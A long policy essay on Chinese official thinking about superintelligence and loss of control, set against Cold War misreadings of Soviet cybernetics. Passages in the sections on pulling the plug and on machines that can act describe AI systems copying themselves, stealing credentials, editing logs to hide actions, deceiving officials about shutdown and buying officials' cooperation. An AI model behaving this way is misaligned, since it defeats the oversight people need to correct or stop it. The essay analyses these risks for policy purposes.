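On 16 November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), signed Qing Yuan. Most of the article is conventional. It praises Xi's July speech, regrets the gap between rich and poor countries, and complains of states that impose export controls. The exception is one sentence that follows passages on forged recordings of politicians, AI attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It calls it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. The article adds that no country can cope with such risks alone.

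An intelligence explosion usually means very fast recursive self-improvement, but Thibodeau notes that some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a burst of progress. The rest of the sentence is still hard to read as a mild claim, because the author links this burst to unexpected goals and a danger to the species.

The proposals are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan recommends better tools for detecting risks, red lines, and help for developing countries, while leaving industry "reasonable room" to experiment. Because rival powers distrust one another, Qing Yuan proposes that they start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate forecasts, public health and disaster relief. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it is a very slow response to possible extinction, and Qing Yuan never asks anyone to slow down the research that might cause the explosion.

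According to Thibodeau, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Those who see a shift in policy can also point to earlier warnings. *People's Daily* printed an interview about the dangers of superintelligence in January, Xi spoke of loss of control in July, and Wang Lihong put it on an official list in September. The editors kept the sentence in an extract from the essay that *Qiushi*'s website ran on 27 November, but the extract adds no independent support.

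On the other reading, the essay expresses the journal's view and binds no one, because it is not a Politburo decision or a speech by Xi. It mentions the danger in one sentence out of several thousand words. Ministries have also ignored many warnings in party journals.

Both readings can be partly right. Officials and scholars can probably now discuss the danger to human survival more freely, which matters in a system where people wait for permission to raise a subject. But the party gives up almost nothing by issuing a warning. The leadership has not announced a rule that would stop laboratories from publishing the weights of their strongest models, or one that would limit how far they can automate their own research, either of which would require the party to give something up.

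### Pausing, talking and "joint guardrails"

American laboratories began asking for slower AI development in the summer of 2026. In a statement that Clark reprints, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier AI development worldwide, which he said would require cooperation with China.

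Beijing rejected the proposed pause, and its foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The News International reports that Amodei also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to continue restricting chip exports to China. Beijing therefore had some reason for suspicion, since a pause on those terms would have preserved the American lead. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China will not put at risk after years of catching up.

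The refusal is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence, and Western observers disagree about what they believe. A government that thought loss of control impossible would have rejected Amodei's terms, but a government that feared it might also have rejected them if it trusted its own laboratories more than his. Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume.

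The two governments have kept talking, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. It may deliver less than its name suggests, because Donald Trump was by then using the term for AI of any kind, and that same month he dismissed fears of extinction as a "hoax".

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Thibodeau recounts, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little. The military point extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

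Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, suggests a possible guardrail in *If AI Has a 20 Percent Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (Zhang, 2026), an interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper. He takes the 20 percent figure from well-known AI scientists and points out that aviation and the drug industry accept only risks far below 1 percent. He wants China and the United States to agree on common limits for loss of control and criminal misuse, starting with ways to detect AI accidents and tell each other about them. Each side would have to give up some secrecy, but neither would have to stop building AI.

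### Pulling the plug

Many people in China think that if an AI system went rogue, the party could simply cut its power, black out the internet and detain those responsible, Lily Kuo reports in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

The party has the means to do all of this. The state owns the main power grids and telephone networks, and no judge would delay the order. The party has also shown that it will accept the disruption. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months. Su thinks this central authority may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster.

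The argument holds for a system that runs in a few known buildings in China, misbehaves visibly, and does work that people could take over again. It also holds for the older dangers, since a chatbot that insults the leadership goes offline the same day and a company that defies the party loses its licence.

The threat of detention works less well when somebody has to report the problem first. It makes engineers more careful, but it also makes them less willing to admit that something has gone wrong. Suppose a rogue program copies itself to new computers, doubling the number it occupies each day, and an engineer notices it when it occupies four. If he reports it at once, the authorities can switch off all four. If he expects to be detained, he may spend eight days trying to fix it quietly, and by then it will occupy 1,024. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang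 for warning colleagues about a new virus, which probably discouraged others from speaking up.

Even a quick report would not help if the program had already left the country. A blackout in China would not stop a server in Singapore, or the copies of Kimi K3 and its successors that foreigners have already downloaded. Beijing also could not have switched off the OpenAI models that broke out in July. The *Qiushi* article acknowledges that no single country can manage these risks.

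A shutdown would also become more disruptive as AI Plus spreads smart devices and agents through the economy. If hospitals, ports and power companies come to depend on them, a blackout would stop much of the country along with the rogue system, and would disable the police networks that the party relies on during emergencies. Leaders would want to be very sure before giving the order. Zhang Hongshi's proposal to keep people ready to take over would reduce the disruption, but only if employers kept paying and training staff they no longer needed day to day.

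Certainty is harder to get when AI agents act quickly. Miailhe expects thousands of agents to act together faster than people can follow, going beyond their original instructions. In July 2026 Caixin ran a piece on the "paradox" of a one-key shutdown, so Chinese experts have evidently noticed that the switch is not as simple as it sounds. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted by The News International, says Chinese regulators have begun this year to shift their focus from what AI says to what it does, but that neither government seems prepared for a real loss of control.

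The argument is weakest for superintelligence. An official deciding whether to shut down a superintelligent system will ask for an assessment of the danger, and by then his staff may well use AI to prepare it. If they use the system in question, or a copy of it, a mistaken or deceptive answer could persuade him that nothing is wrong, leaving him with no reason to use his power to shut it down.

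## How foreign governments misread party-states' technology programmes

Foreigners who want to know what Chinese leaders think about superintelligence mostly read what Chinese officials and laboratories publish. In the 1960s American intelligence analysts read Soviet writing on cybernetics in much the same way, and some concluded that a computer-run Soviet economy would soon overwhelm the West.

### The cybernetics scare

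Alarm about Soviet cybernetics began in August 1961, two months before the party's Programme endorsed the field. That month, Gerovitch recounts in Baltic Worlds, senior CIA research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to use cybernetic control for "the shaping of society as a whole". The agency set up a task force on the subject under the analyst John Ford. An American reviewer of *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* suggested that Khrushchev might have been thinking of cybernetics when he threatened to "bury" the West.

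On 15 October 1962 Ford spoke at the house of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to an audience that included the attorney general, Robert Kennedy. Ford was describing the threat from a "fundamentally cybernetic strategy in the construction of communism" when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Senior officials still wanted to hear the rest. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president. He wrote as a private citizen, because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He claimed that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War with cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it.

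On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets a tremendous advantage, and that by 1970 self-teaching computers might manage whole groups of Soviet industries. He concluded that if Americans kept neglecting the subject, "we are finished". In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel that would compare the two countries' work.

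### What the CIA reported and what existed

The CIA kept issuing warnings while the panel met and after it had stopped. In February 1964 the agency sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government. The report's claims about the planned national network contrast sharply with the equipment at TsEMI, the institute that was supposed to develop the network.

| Date of report | What the CIA reported | What existed |
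|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects were drawing up plans for the network's Moscow centre, on a chosen site | TsEMI had a few rooms and no computer; workers finished its building in the mid-1970s |
| 1965 | Regional links would connect the computer centres by 1967 | TsEMI got its first computer in 1967, and its first network joined two machines |
| 1966 | The country had 350 computer centres that "might become nodes" | Most centres had one machine and no connection to any other |

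The last of these, the CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), is more careful in its details than in its conclusions. It counted 240 centres at the end of 1964 and 350 a year later, but according to a footnote, the extra 110 were "built or identified" during the year, so some of the growth came from analysts finding centres that already existed. The report describes the network as still at an early stage and in need of several thousand more centres. It also notes that Americans who attended a Soviet conference on automatic control thought most of the computer control work was still at the planning stage.

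Yet the same report describes the network as "destined to become" the nervous system of the Soviet government, and finds a "marked acceleration" in Soviet efforts. Busy military readers would probably have remembered the phrase about the nervous system. One Air Force commander warned that Moscow might impose a "cybernated" command centre on the Americans.

### How the analysts went wrong

Foreign governments began by mistaking enthusiasts' claims for government policy. Aksel Berg's Council on Cybernetics wanted money and recognition for its field, so its publications described what computers could do for communism if they were bought. The party had repeated some of these claims in its Programme, which made the mistake easier, but a party programme states aims and does not commit money to a network. CIA analysts writing on Soviet artificial intelligence research in 1964 acknowledged that they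 had relied chiefly on open Soviet literature. The CIA used the East German party newspaper, *Neues Deutschland*, for an item on Glushkov's institute in Kyiv.

The analysts also treated plans as capability. They took the choice of a building site as evidence that a command centre was coming. In March 1965 a Soviet official announced that 119 plants would get computers within two years. The 1966 report presents this as a sign of the leadership's growing interest, which it was, but the analysts could not tell from it whether the computers would arrive or what the plants would do with them.

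Foreign governments also assumed that ministries would carry out whatever the centre approved. The 1964 study of artificial intelligence predicted that better machine decisions would help "a relatively monolithic system, such as the Soviet one". In fact, the Soviet statistical agency and planning committee were fighting over who would own the network.

These mistakes compound. If half of what enthusiasts propose becomes policy, half of those policies receive equipment, and officials carry out half of the equipped ones, only one proposal in eight produces a working system. An analyst who assumes that every stage succeeds would overestimate the number of working systems by a factor of eight.

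Relying on open publications made foreign governments' misreadings worse, because the people with the most to publish often still lacked support. The Ministry of Defence already had the money for its own network, so it had no reason to promote it in journals.

Ford, like Berg, was arguing for a national effort at home. Ernest Kolman had defended cybernetics in 1954 by pointing to what the Americans spent on it, and eight years later Ford urged Americans to take it up because the Soviets had. Kolman's evidence was better because it concerned budgets.

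### What persuaded the sceptics

The economist Kenneth Arrow, who later joined Wiesner's panel, wrote about Soviet mathematical planning in a letter of 1 November 1962, before the president had asked for a study. He judged that it amounted to no more than the operations research that American corporations were already doing. He also wrote that nobody had worked out how to make good use of all the economic data the Soviets collected. He did not think the American economy would become perfectly stable even if the United States could computerise its political decisions, and he thought computers might serve merely as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

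The panel also included the mathematician John Tukey and the computer scientist Willis Ware, who could judge how hard it would be to build what the Soviet articles described. It met several times in 1963, until Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended its work. Herbert Simon, an artificial intelligence pioneer who took part, wrote in his memoirs that the panel had called the CIA's document "a fairy story". He wrote this almost thirty years later, when the outcome was known, but Arrow's letter shows that at least one member had reached a similar view at the time.

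In 1964 Wiesner visited the Soviet Union to see the results of what he called its "cybernetics binge". The only modern automated factory he could find bottled champagne. This was weak evidence about Soviet industry as a whole, because his hosts were unlikely to show him a missile plant, but it did come from direct observation.

The CIA's later work paid more attention to how people used computers. A memorandum by its economists describes Soviet computers that stood unused for months because nobody could program them. By March 1985 the agency was confident enough to subtitle its assessment *Soviet Computer Technology* "Little Prospect for Catching Up".

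### Whether the scare helped American computing

Simon joked that the panel had been too honest, because a frightening report would have brought his field all the money it could use. Even so, from 1963 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded a large computing project at MIT, and Marvin Minsky remembered having more money than he could spend. Gerovitch suggests that the scare drew American science administrators' attention to how people and computers work together.

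J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, was close to Wiesner and had worked with two members of the panel. But he had published his idea of linked "thinking centers" in 1960, and he started at ARPA two weeks before Ford's talk at McNamara's house. He persuaded the Pentagon by arguing that military command needed computers that responded immediately, an argument that would have worked without any Soviet programme. The scare may have made officials more willing to listen to him. It also made the word "cybernetics" sound communist, and Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cybernetician, remembered officials neglecting his field afterwards.

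### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Western analysts now disagree about China's intentions. Most of their evidence concerns AGI, which a company can pursue without expecting superintelligence, as Thibodeau noted.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues that AGI is a top priority for the party. It traces the idea from a 2017 national plan to a state-backed institute for general AI, founded in Beijing in 2020, and then to April 2025, when Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. The institute is good evidence that some public money goes explicitly to AGI. Much of the rest of the article's argument resembles the CIA's reading of the 1961 Programme. The article finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi that did not use the term, and it treats AI Plus as a commitment to AGI, although that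 programme's targets are measured in devices and agents. It even predicts that Beijing will promote large models as "cyberneticist operating systems" for the economy.

The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous, since it can just mean "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, describes what happened after the Politburo used the term in 2023. An article in *People's Daily* explained that it meant systems able to do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then listed it for funding alongside the metaverse, and asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips. But Qian points out that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI separately from general-purpose models, which suggests that its drafters meant more than general-purpose AI. She still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

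Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China was not racing to build AGI. They found no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI, and wrote that most of the influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They noted that American companies use the supposed race to argue against regulation, much as Simon could have used the Soviet threat to get funding.

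ChinaTalk's sceptic compares Chinese and American spending on AI. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised a trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, to cover everything from chips to robots. The backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. Both figures were promises, but the gap in actual spending was similar. Amazon invested $77.8 billion in 2024, while Alibaba's celebrated new plan came to about $17.5 billion a year.

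China's chip supply is harder to interpret. Those who doubt that China is racing to build AGI say it added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small centres because no investor believed in AGI. Their opponents answer that American export controls kept the best chips out. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research told DW that many advanced chips still enter China through the grey market, and that Chinese firms rent computing power abroad. Counting the data centres inside China may therefore miss much of the computing power its laboratories use, whereas counting Soviet computer centres exaggerated what Soviet planners had.

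The evidence from 2026 has strengthened the believers' case about companies more than about the state. In May the founder of DeepSeek told investors at a closed meeting that he was committed to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Private remarks are usually better evidence than speeches, but founders also have reason to impress investors. Martin Chorzempa, whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe, and calls himself an outlier. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders judge each new development without assuming it leads to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly stresses robots and driverless taxis, where China is strong.

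On balance, several Chinese laboratories seem to be trying to build AGI with the chips they can get, while the leadership supports them without having made the economy depend on their success. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, although laboratory leaders said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing theirs. Such limits would be better evidence of the leadership's intentions than another speech, because China would lose some of the foreign users it has worked to attract.

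The number of times official documents use the word "superintelligence" is an unreliable measure of a government's commitment to it. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so an analyst in Beijing who searched American documents for that term could mistake the renaming for a national commitment to superintelligence.

### Dismissing a programme that is real

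Routinely distrusting Soviet boasts could also mislead an analyst. When Moscow announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental missile, many people in the West doubted it until October, when the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit. Americans then overcorrected and feared a "missile gap", until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had very few such missiles in place. A CIA compilation of its Soviet estimates attributes much of their improvement to advances in technical intelligence gathering.

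China's bomb was harder to foresee from rhetoric, because Mao had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946 and never took it back. In January 1955 he approved a programme to build one. American analysts knew about the programme but misjudged its progress. In August 1964 they had photographs of a test site that looked almost ready. They thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely because they believed China lacked the plutonium, but China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October.

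Qian fears that foreigners will make a similar mistake about AI by listening for talk of AGI or self-improvement and missing Chinese laboratories that automate their research without using those words. Photographs would help less than they did with missiles, because the most visible sign of such work might be another data centre, and China already has many that are half empty.

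## What the historical record predicts and where the comparison fails

Analysts need predictions that events could prove wrong if they want to avoid either believing every Chinese plan or dismissing them all. The history of cybernetics supports six such predictions, though their quality is uneven.

### Six predictions

The party will give the technology a Marxist name and endorse it, but only if the technology offers leaders something they want and its promoters do not claim a share in government. A party that claims to rule through scientific knowledge cannot comfortably leave a powerful science to its rivals, so it finds a Marxist justification for the science once it proves useful. The Chinese party has already done this for AI in general, first with "new quality productive forces" and then with a theory of stages. According to China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*,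 the justice ministry teaches that farming societies were governed by experience, industrial societies by rules, and that Xi's China is governed by data. Superintelligence is a harder case. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for AGI. A party document that treats superintelligence as a stage of socialism as well as a danger would be a sign that the party is absorbing it too.

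If the Soviet pattern holds, military and industrial users should get results before planners do, because they have money, an agreed goal and a quick way to see whether something works. Which users get funded first would be a sign of this, though military budgets are mostly secret. So far the evidence is mixed. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that "intelligentization" became a formal military objective in 2019, six years before AI Plus. But private companies built the language models, hundreds of millions of ordinary people use them, and local governments adopted them within weeks. The Soviet pattern depended on scarce computers that generals could keep to themselves, which is impossible with a model that anyone may download.

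Officials who control the data behind tools that expose them, or who can shut those tools down, will resist them, much as Soviet directors resisted ASUs. China's anti-corruption system, Zero Trust, fits this prediction well. A researcher quoted in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* said the team limited the system to a few places to "avoid triggering large-scale resistance among bureaucrats". These places were mostly poor and remote. A party inspector in Jiangxi said no officials wanted to hand over their data, though they usually did so under a little pressure.

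Since then, however, party inspectors have adopted AI. Their top commission endorsed it in January 2026 (Yang, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*). *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of an essay by Lü Jingsheng, lists some results. In Jingmen, Hubei, 43 data models flagged over 3,900 suspicious entries, which produced 85 leads. In a Sichuan county, software flagged a nursing home for spending 20 percent more per destitute resident than the county average, and investigators found that its deputy director had fabricated care subsidies. Lü writes for a neo-Maoist institute and wants inspectors to use AI more, so he had little reason to include failures.

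Most of the people in his examples are junior, but China.com reports a more senior case, Yao Qian, a former department head at the securities regulator who took 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether. The prediction should therefore be narrower. Officials resist tools that outsiders or subordinates could use against them, but their superiors like tools that expose the people below them. A good test is whether a county inspector is ever allowed to run such a program on the assets of provincial leaders.

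Agencies will fight over data and budgets, because information gives an office something to bargain with, and they will continue until a superior gains enough from sharing to force it on them. The Star's *China launches new data agency* (2023) reports that about 15 organisations regulated data, and that several ministries and over a dozen local governments had set up their own data centres or bureaus. The government created a National Data Administration that year and issued rules on sharing in June 2025. In its commentary on the rules, the justice ministry admits that departments have been "unwilling to share" and "not daring to share". Officials may suffer for releasing the wrong file, so it is fairly safe to release nothing, a problem Soviet engineers would have recognised. Another set of rules ordering the same departments to share the same data would be a clear sign that the fight continues.

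The official vocabulary will probably outlive any reform it stood for. Scientists and officials learn which words bring money, and repeating them commits nobody to anything. This requires a word broad enough to fit any project, and a party that controls funding and promotion. "Data" is already used this way. In 2020 China named it a "factor of production", alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and since 2024 companies may list it among their assets. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) found that 136 listed companies had entered 3.8 billion yuan of data on their books by the end of 2025, partly to make their finances look stronger. AI Plus contains less reform to begin with, because its drafters, unlike the Soviet cyberneticians, mostly don't want to change how the state makes decisions. Still, if the use of devices and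 agents reached 90 percent in 2030, on schedule, while offices worked much as before, that would suggest the same pattern.

Finally, the party will recognise political danger before loss of control, because it has experienced only the first. A serious accident in China could reverse that order. The evidence so far fits this prediction, including Chen Yixin's list of dangers and the way companies test their models. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT, a state research academy, gives loss of control "medium-low priority" because it would be very severe but seems unlikely soon. Chinese tests mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Lee adds that Chinese developers usually worry more about politically sensitive content than about what a future model might be able to do.

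The sign of change would be a binding rule, with penalties, on something like self-copying or automated research. We can't tell from the history how long that might take.

Anyone who derives these six predictions in December 2026 already knows how Chinese officials have treated AI so far, and will tend to pick the parts of Soviet history that match. Whether the remaining predicted signs appear is therefore a better test than the existing evidence.

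### What China has that the Soviet Union lacked

A Soviet factory director hid spare capacity because the ministry would otherwise raise his target. If the owner of a private Chinese steelworks uses AI to save fuel, he keeps most of the saving, so he has good reason to give the program true figures. The ASU record is a poor guide to private industry, but a better one to government offices and to state firms whose superiors set their targets.

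Private companies can also start projects that ministries would not. Stone, a computer company that engineers founded in 1984, quickly overtook the state's efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters, according to Bequelin. The Soviet optimal-planning institute, TsEMI, waited four years for its first computer, whereas DeepSeek's founder could buy chips with money from his hedge fund.

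The old problem recurs when private firms have to give something to the state. Official data exchanges handled or registered about 20 percent of data transactions in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission finds that private firms are still hesitant to take part. As of 2023, most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange came from government agencies and state firms.

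Bad hardware was a valid excuse in the Soviet Union but is much less of one in China, where three agencies reportedly restricted small data centres in June 2026 because local governments had built too many. The best chips are still scarce. Asia Society describes a new Huawei system that makes up for weaker chips by joining 8,192 of them together, an expensive method that works for training models but does much less to lower the cost of running them. This shortage may delay a Chinese superintelligence, but it does not explain why a city would report false figures.

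Some Chinese cities still falsify their figures. In June 2026 the party publicised the case of Nanning, a regional capital that had inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, explains the method. The city put a value on 15 plots of land that three state companies had received for free. The companies paid the city for the plots, and the city recorded the money as revenue, then returned it as compensation. It used one plot as many as 18 times. A program that checked the revenue against bank records would have confirmed that the payments took place. To detect the fraud, it would also have needed records showing the refunds and that the companies had received the land for free.

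Unlike OGAS, AI is also useful without a reform of the ministries. Glushkov's network was of little use until rival agencies joined it, so a finance minister could lead a successful campaign against it. A language model can draft letters for a single office on the day it arrives. The failure of OGAS is therefore no reason to expect China to fail at adopting AI, though its use will probably stay within individual agencies.

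Chinese party researchers spent years studying the Soviet collapse, and in a speech in late 2012 Xi blamed it on wavering convictions and the Soviet party's loss of control over the army. That explanation gives Chinese leaders good reason to keep the economy growing and watch for dissent. It also makes Gorbachev's openness look like a fatal mistake, and openness is one way for leaders to get bad news about a policy or a machine. Studying the collapse has probably made the party better at using technology but not much better at learning that something has gone wrong.

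### When the machine can act

Soviet officials could defeat a planning computer by not acting on its plan, and such delay protected them for decades. Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that current AI systems sometimes steal login details or edit their own logs to hide what they have done, without being asked to. Once a system like that has access to a payments network, delay would no longer protect anyone, because an official who does nothing leaves it running.

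Rivalry between agencies might then help slightly. A system that had taken over one ministry's computers would have more trouble reaching another's if that ministry had refused to connect them. But a superintelligent system might also win officials over one at a time by giving each agency what Glushkov could not, such as a bigger budget or a flattering set of accounts. This is speculation, and the events of 1970 can't test it, because Garbuzov was arguing with Glushkov, not with a system that could make its own offers.

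### Climate, the bomb, the internet and genetics

The cases of cybernetics under party rule are few, and they influenced one another. East German planners read Soviet books, and Song Jian studied in Moscow. Even Chile's Flores reportedly had the Soviet model in mind, as something to avoid. If a pattern has an even chance of appearing in any one country, four independent countries would all show it by chance one time in 16. But if East Germany and China copied the Soviet Union, only two of the four cases are independent, and all four would show the pattern by chance one time in four. Because the cybernetics cases are such limited evidence, it helps to look at how party-states handled other technologies and dangers.

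Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, proposes climate change as an analogy for AI. For years China resisted binding commitments on climate, and some commentators called global warming a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Chan places the turning point in a study that twelve Chinese government agencies published in 2006 after four years of work, which found that climate change was already threatening the country's food supply. Talk of a conspiracy stopped after 2011, when clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan. On this analogy, foreign warnings about AI will achieve little until Chinese agencies themselves find that AI endangers China. Beijing's present position on AI resembles its early one on climate. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes a government that wants an equal role in setting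 international standards.

The analogy gives reason for hope about the outcome but not about the speed. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao still said that for developing countries the economy came first. About nine years passed between the start of the study and the 2011 plan. At that pace, a similar study of AI begun in 2027 would shape policy in about 2036. China also found that it could sell solar panels and electric cars to the world, whereas slowing AI would mean selling less.

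Both party-states built nuclear weapons first and accepted limits on them later. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. China denounced the ban, tested its own bomb in 1964 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. This history suggests that Beijing would refuse limits on AI while it is behind, and negotiate after it has caught up or had a serious scare. The state visit of September 2026 fits that pattern so far. Lee reports that the White House announced a channel for communicating about superintelligence incidents, and that neither side agreed to slow anything down. But a nuclear hotline is useful because each leader controls his own missiles, and a leader who has lost control of an AI system could use such a channel only to report it.

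The Chinese Communist Party kept control of the internet, even though the technology was expected to weaken it. The party filtered foreign sites and made companies responsible for what their users posted, efforts that President Bill Clinton compared in 2000 to nailing jelly to a wall. It also gained online shopping and better surveillance. AI Plus looks more like this than like Soviet cybernetics, because people actually use the technology. The experience may also help explain the belief that officials could simply unplug a rogue AI, but a rogue AI, unlike a banned website, could search for ways around the controls.

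The worst precedent is Lysenko's victory over genetics, which Stalin backed and which damaged Soviet biology for nearly two decades. The AI equivalent would be a leader who staked his authority on a claim, such as that machines can never escape human control, and punished people who found otherwise. That looks unlikely while the armed forces need AI that works and scientists can warn about superintelligence in *People's Daily*. But it is conceivable in a country where Mao, as Bequelin recalls, repeatedly persecuted scientists. A milder form of silence can occur without persecution. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but does not publish the results.

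These comparisons lead to different forecasts of what would happen if a Chinese laboratory told the government that its newest model had copied itself outside the company's network.

| If the closest precedent is | Beijing would probably |
|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Praise "controllable AI", fund institutes for it, and leave the laboratories' methods much as they were |
| Climate change | Order a study by its own agencies and act some years later |
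| Nuclear weapons | Keep the report secret, perhaps warn Washington, and go on building |
| The internet | License and monitor the laboratories while spreading the technology further |
| Genetics | Punish the people who reported it |

Beijing could do several of these at once. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, doubts that developers would fare well under Chinese law if their agents escaped and hacked a government agency, so Beijing might tighten its rules sensibly and still punish whoever reported the incident. The internet seems to be the best precedent for everyday use, and nuclear weapons for dealings with the United States. Cybernetics is most useful for predicting what happens inside ministries, where most of the recorded resistance occurred. None of the five precedents involved a technology that could make its own plans.

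### What any large organisation would do

Several of the six predictions would also hold in countries that have never had a Leninist party, so seeing them come true in China would show only that China has a bureaucracy. Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025) calls data silos a massive problem for governments everywhere. The US military paid for much of early American computing. American police officers have switched off the body cameras meant to record them. A small American drinks company, Long Island Iced Tea, adopted fashionable technical vocabulary when it renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017, and its share price more than doubled in a day.

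People outside party-states also want to win with superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from RAND, an American research organisation, that aims to secure both humanity's survival and "U.S. geopolitical advantage" through the transition to superintelligence.

The predictions about doctrine and political danger are more specific to party-states. Companies and democratic governments have slogans too, but American scientists don't need a party journal to rule that a subject is acceptable. Democratic leaders can also be slow to recognise loss of control, but scientists who disagree can publish, sue and campaign for the leaders' opponents. Nobody in China could oppose the one-child policy in these ways, which helps explain why it lasted 35 years. A party without organised opponents can also reverse itself quickly once its leaders agree, as China's did over Covid.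 A long period of official calm about AI followed by sudden, sweeping restrictions would therefore fit a party-state better than a democracy, where the argument would start earlier and take longer to settle.

Officials in every country commonly resist exposure, but they succeed more often where they can keep outsiders away from the records. In 2016 an international group of journalists searched the Panama Papers, 11.5 million leaked documents from a law firm, and found offshore companies linked to relatives of several Chinese leaders, including Xi's brother-in-law. The journalists needed software for the search, but they didn't need any official's permission. Chinese censors deleted the reports. Party inspectors now have much better software than those journalists had, but their superiors decide whose relatives they may look up.
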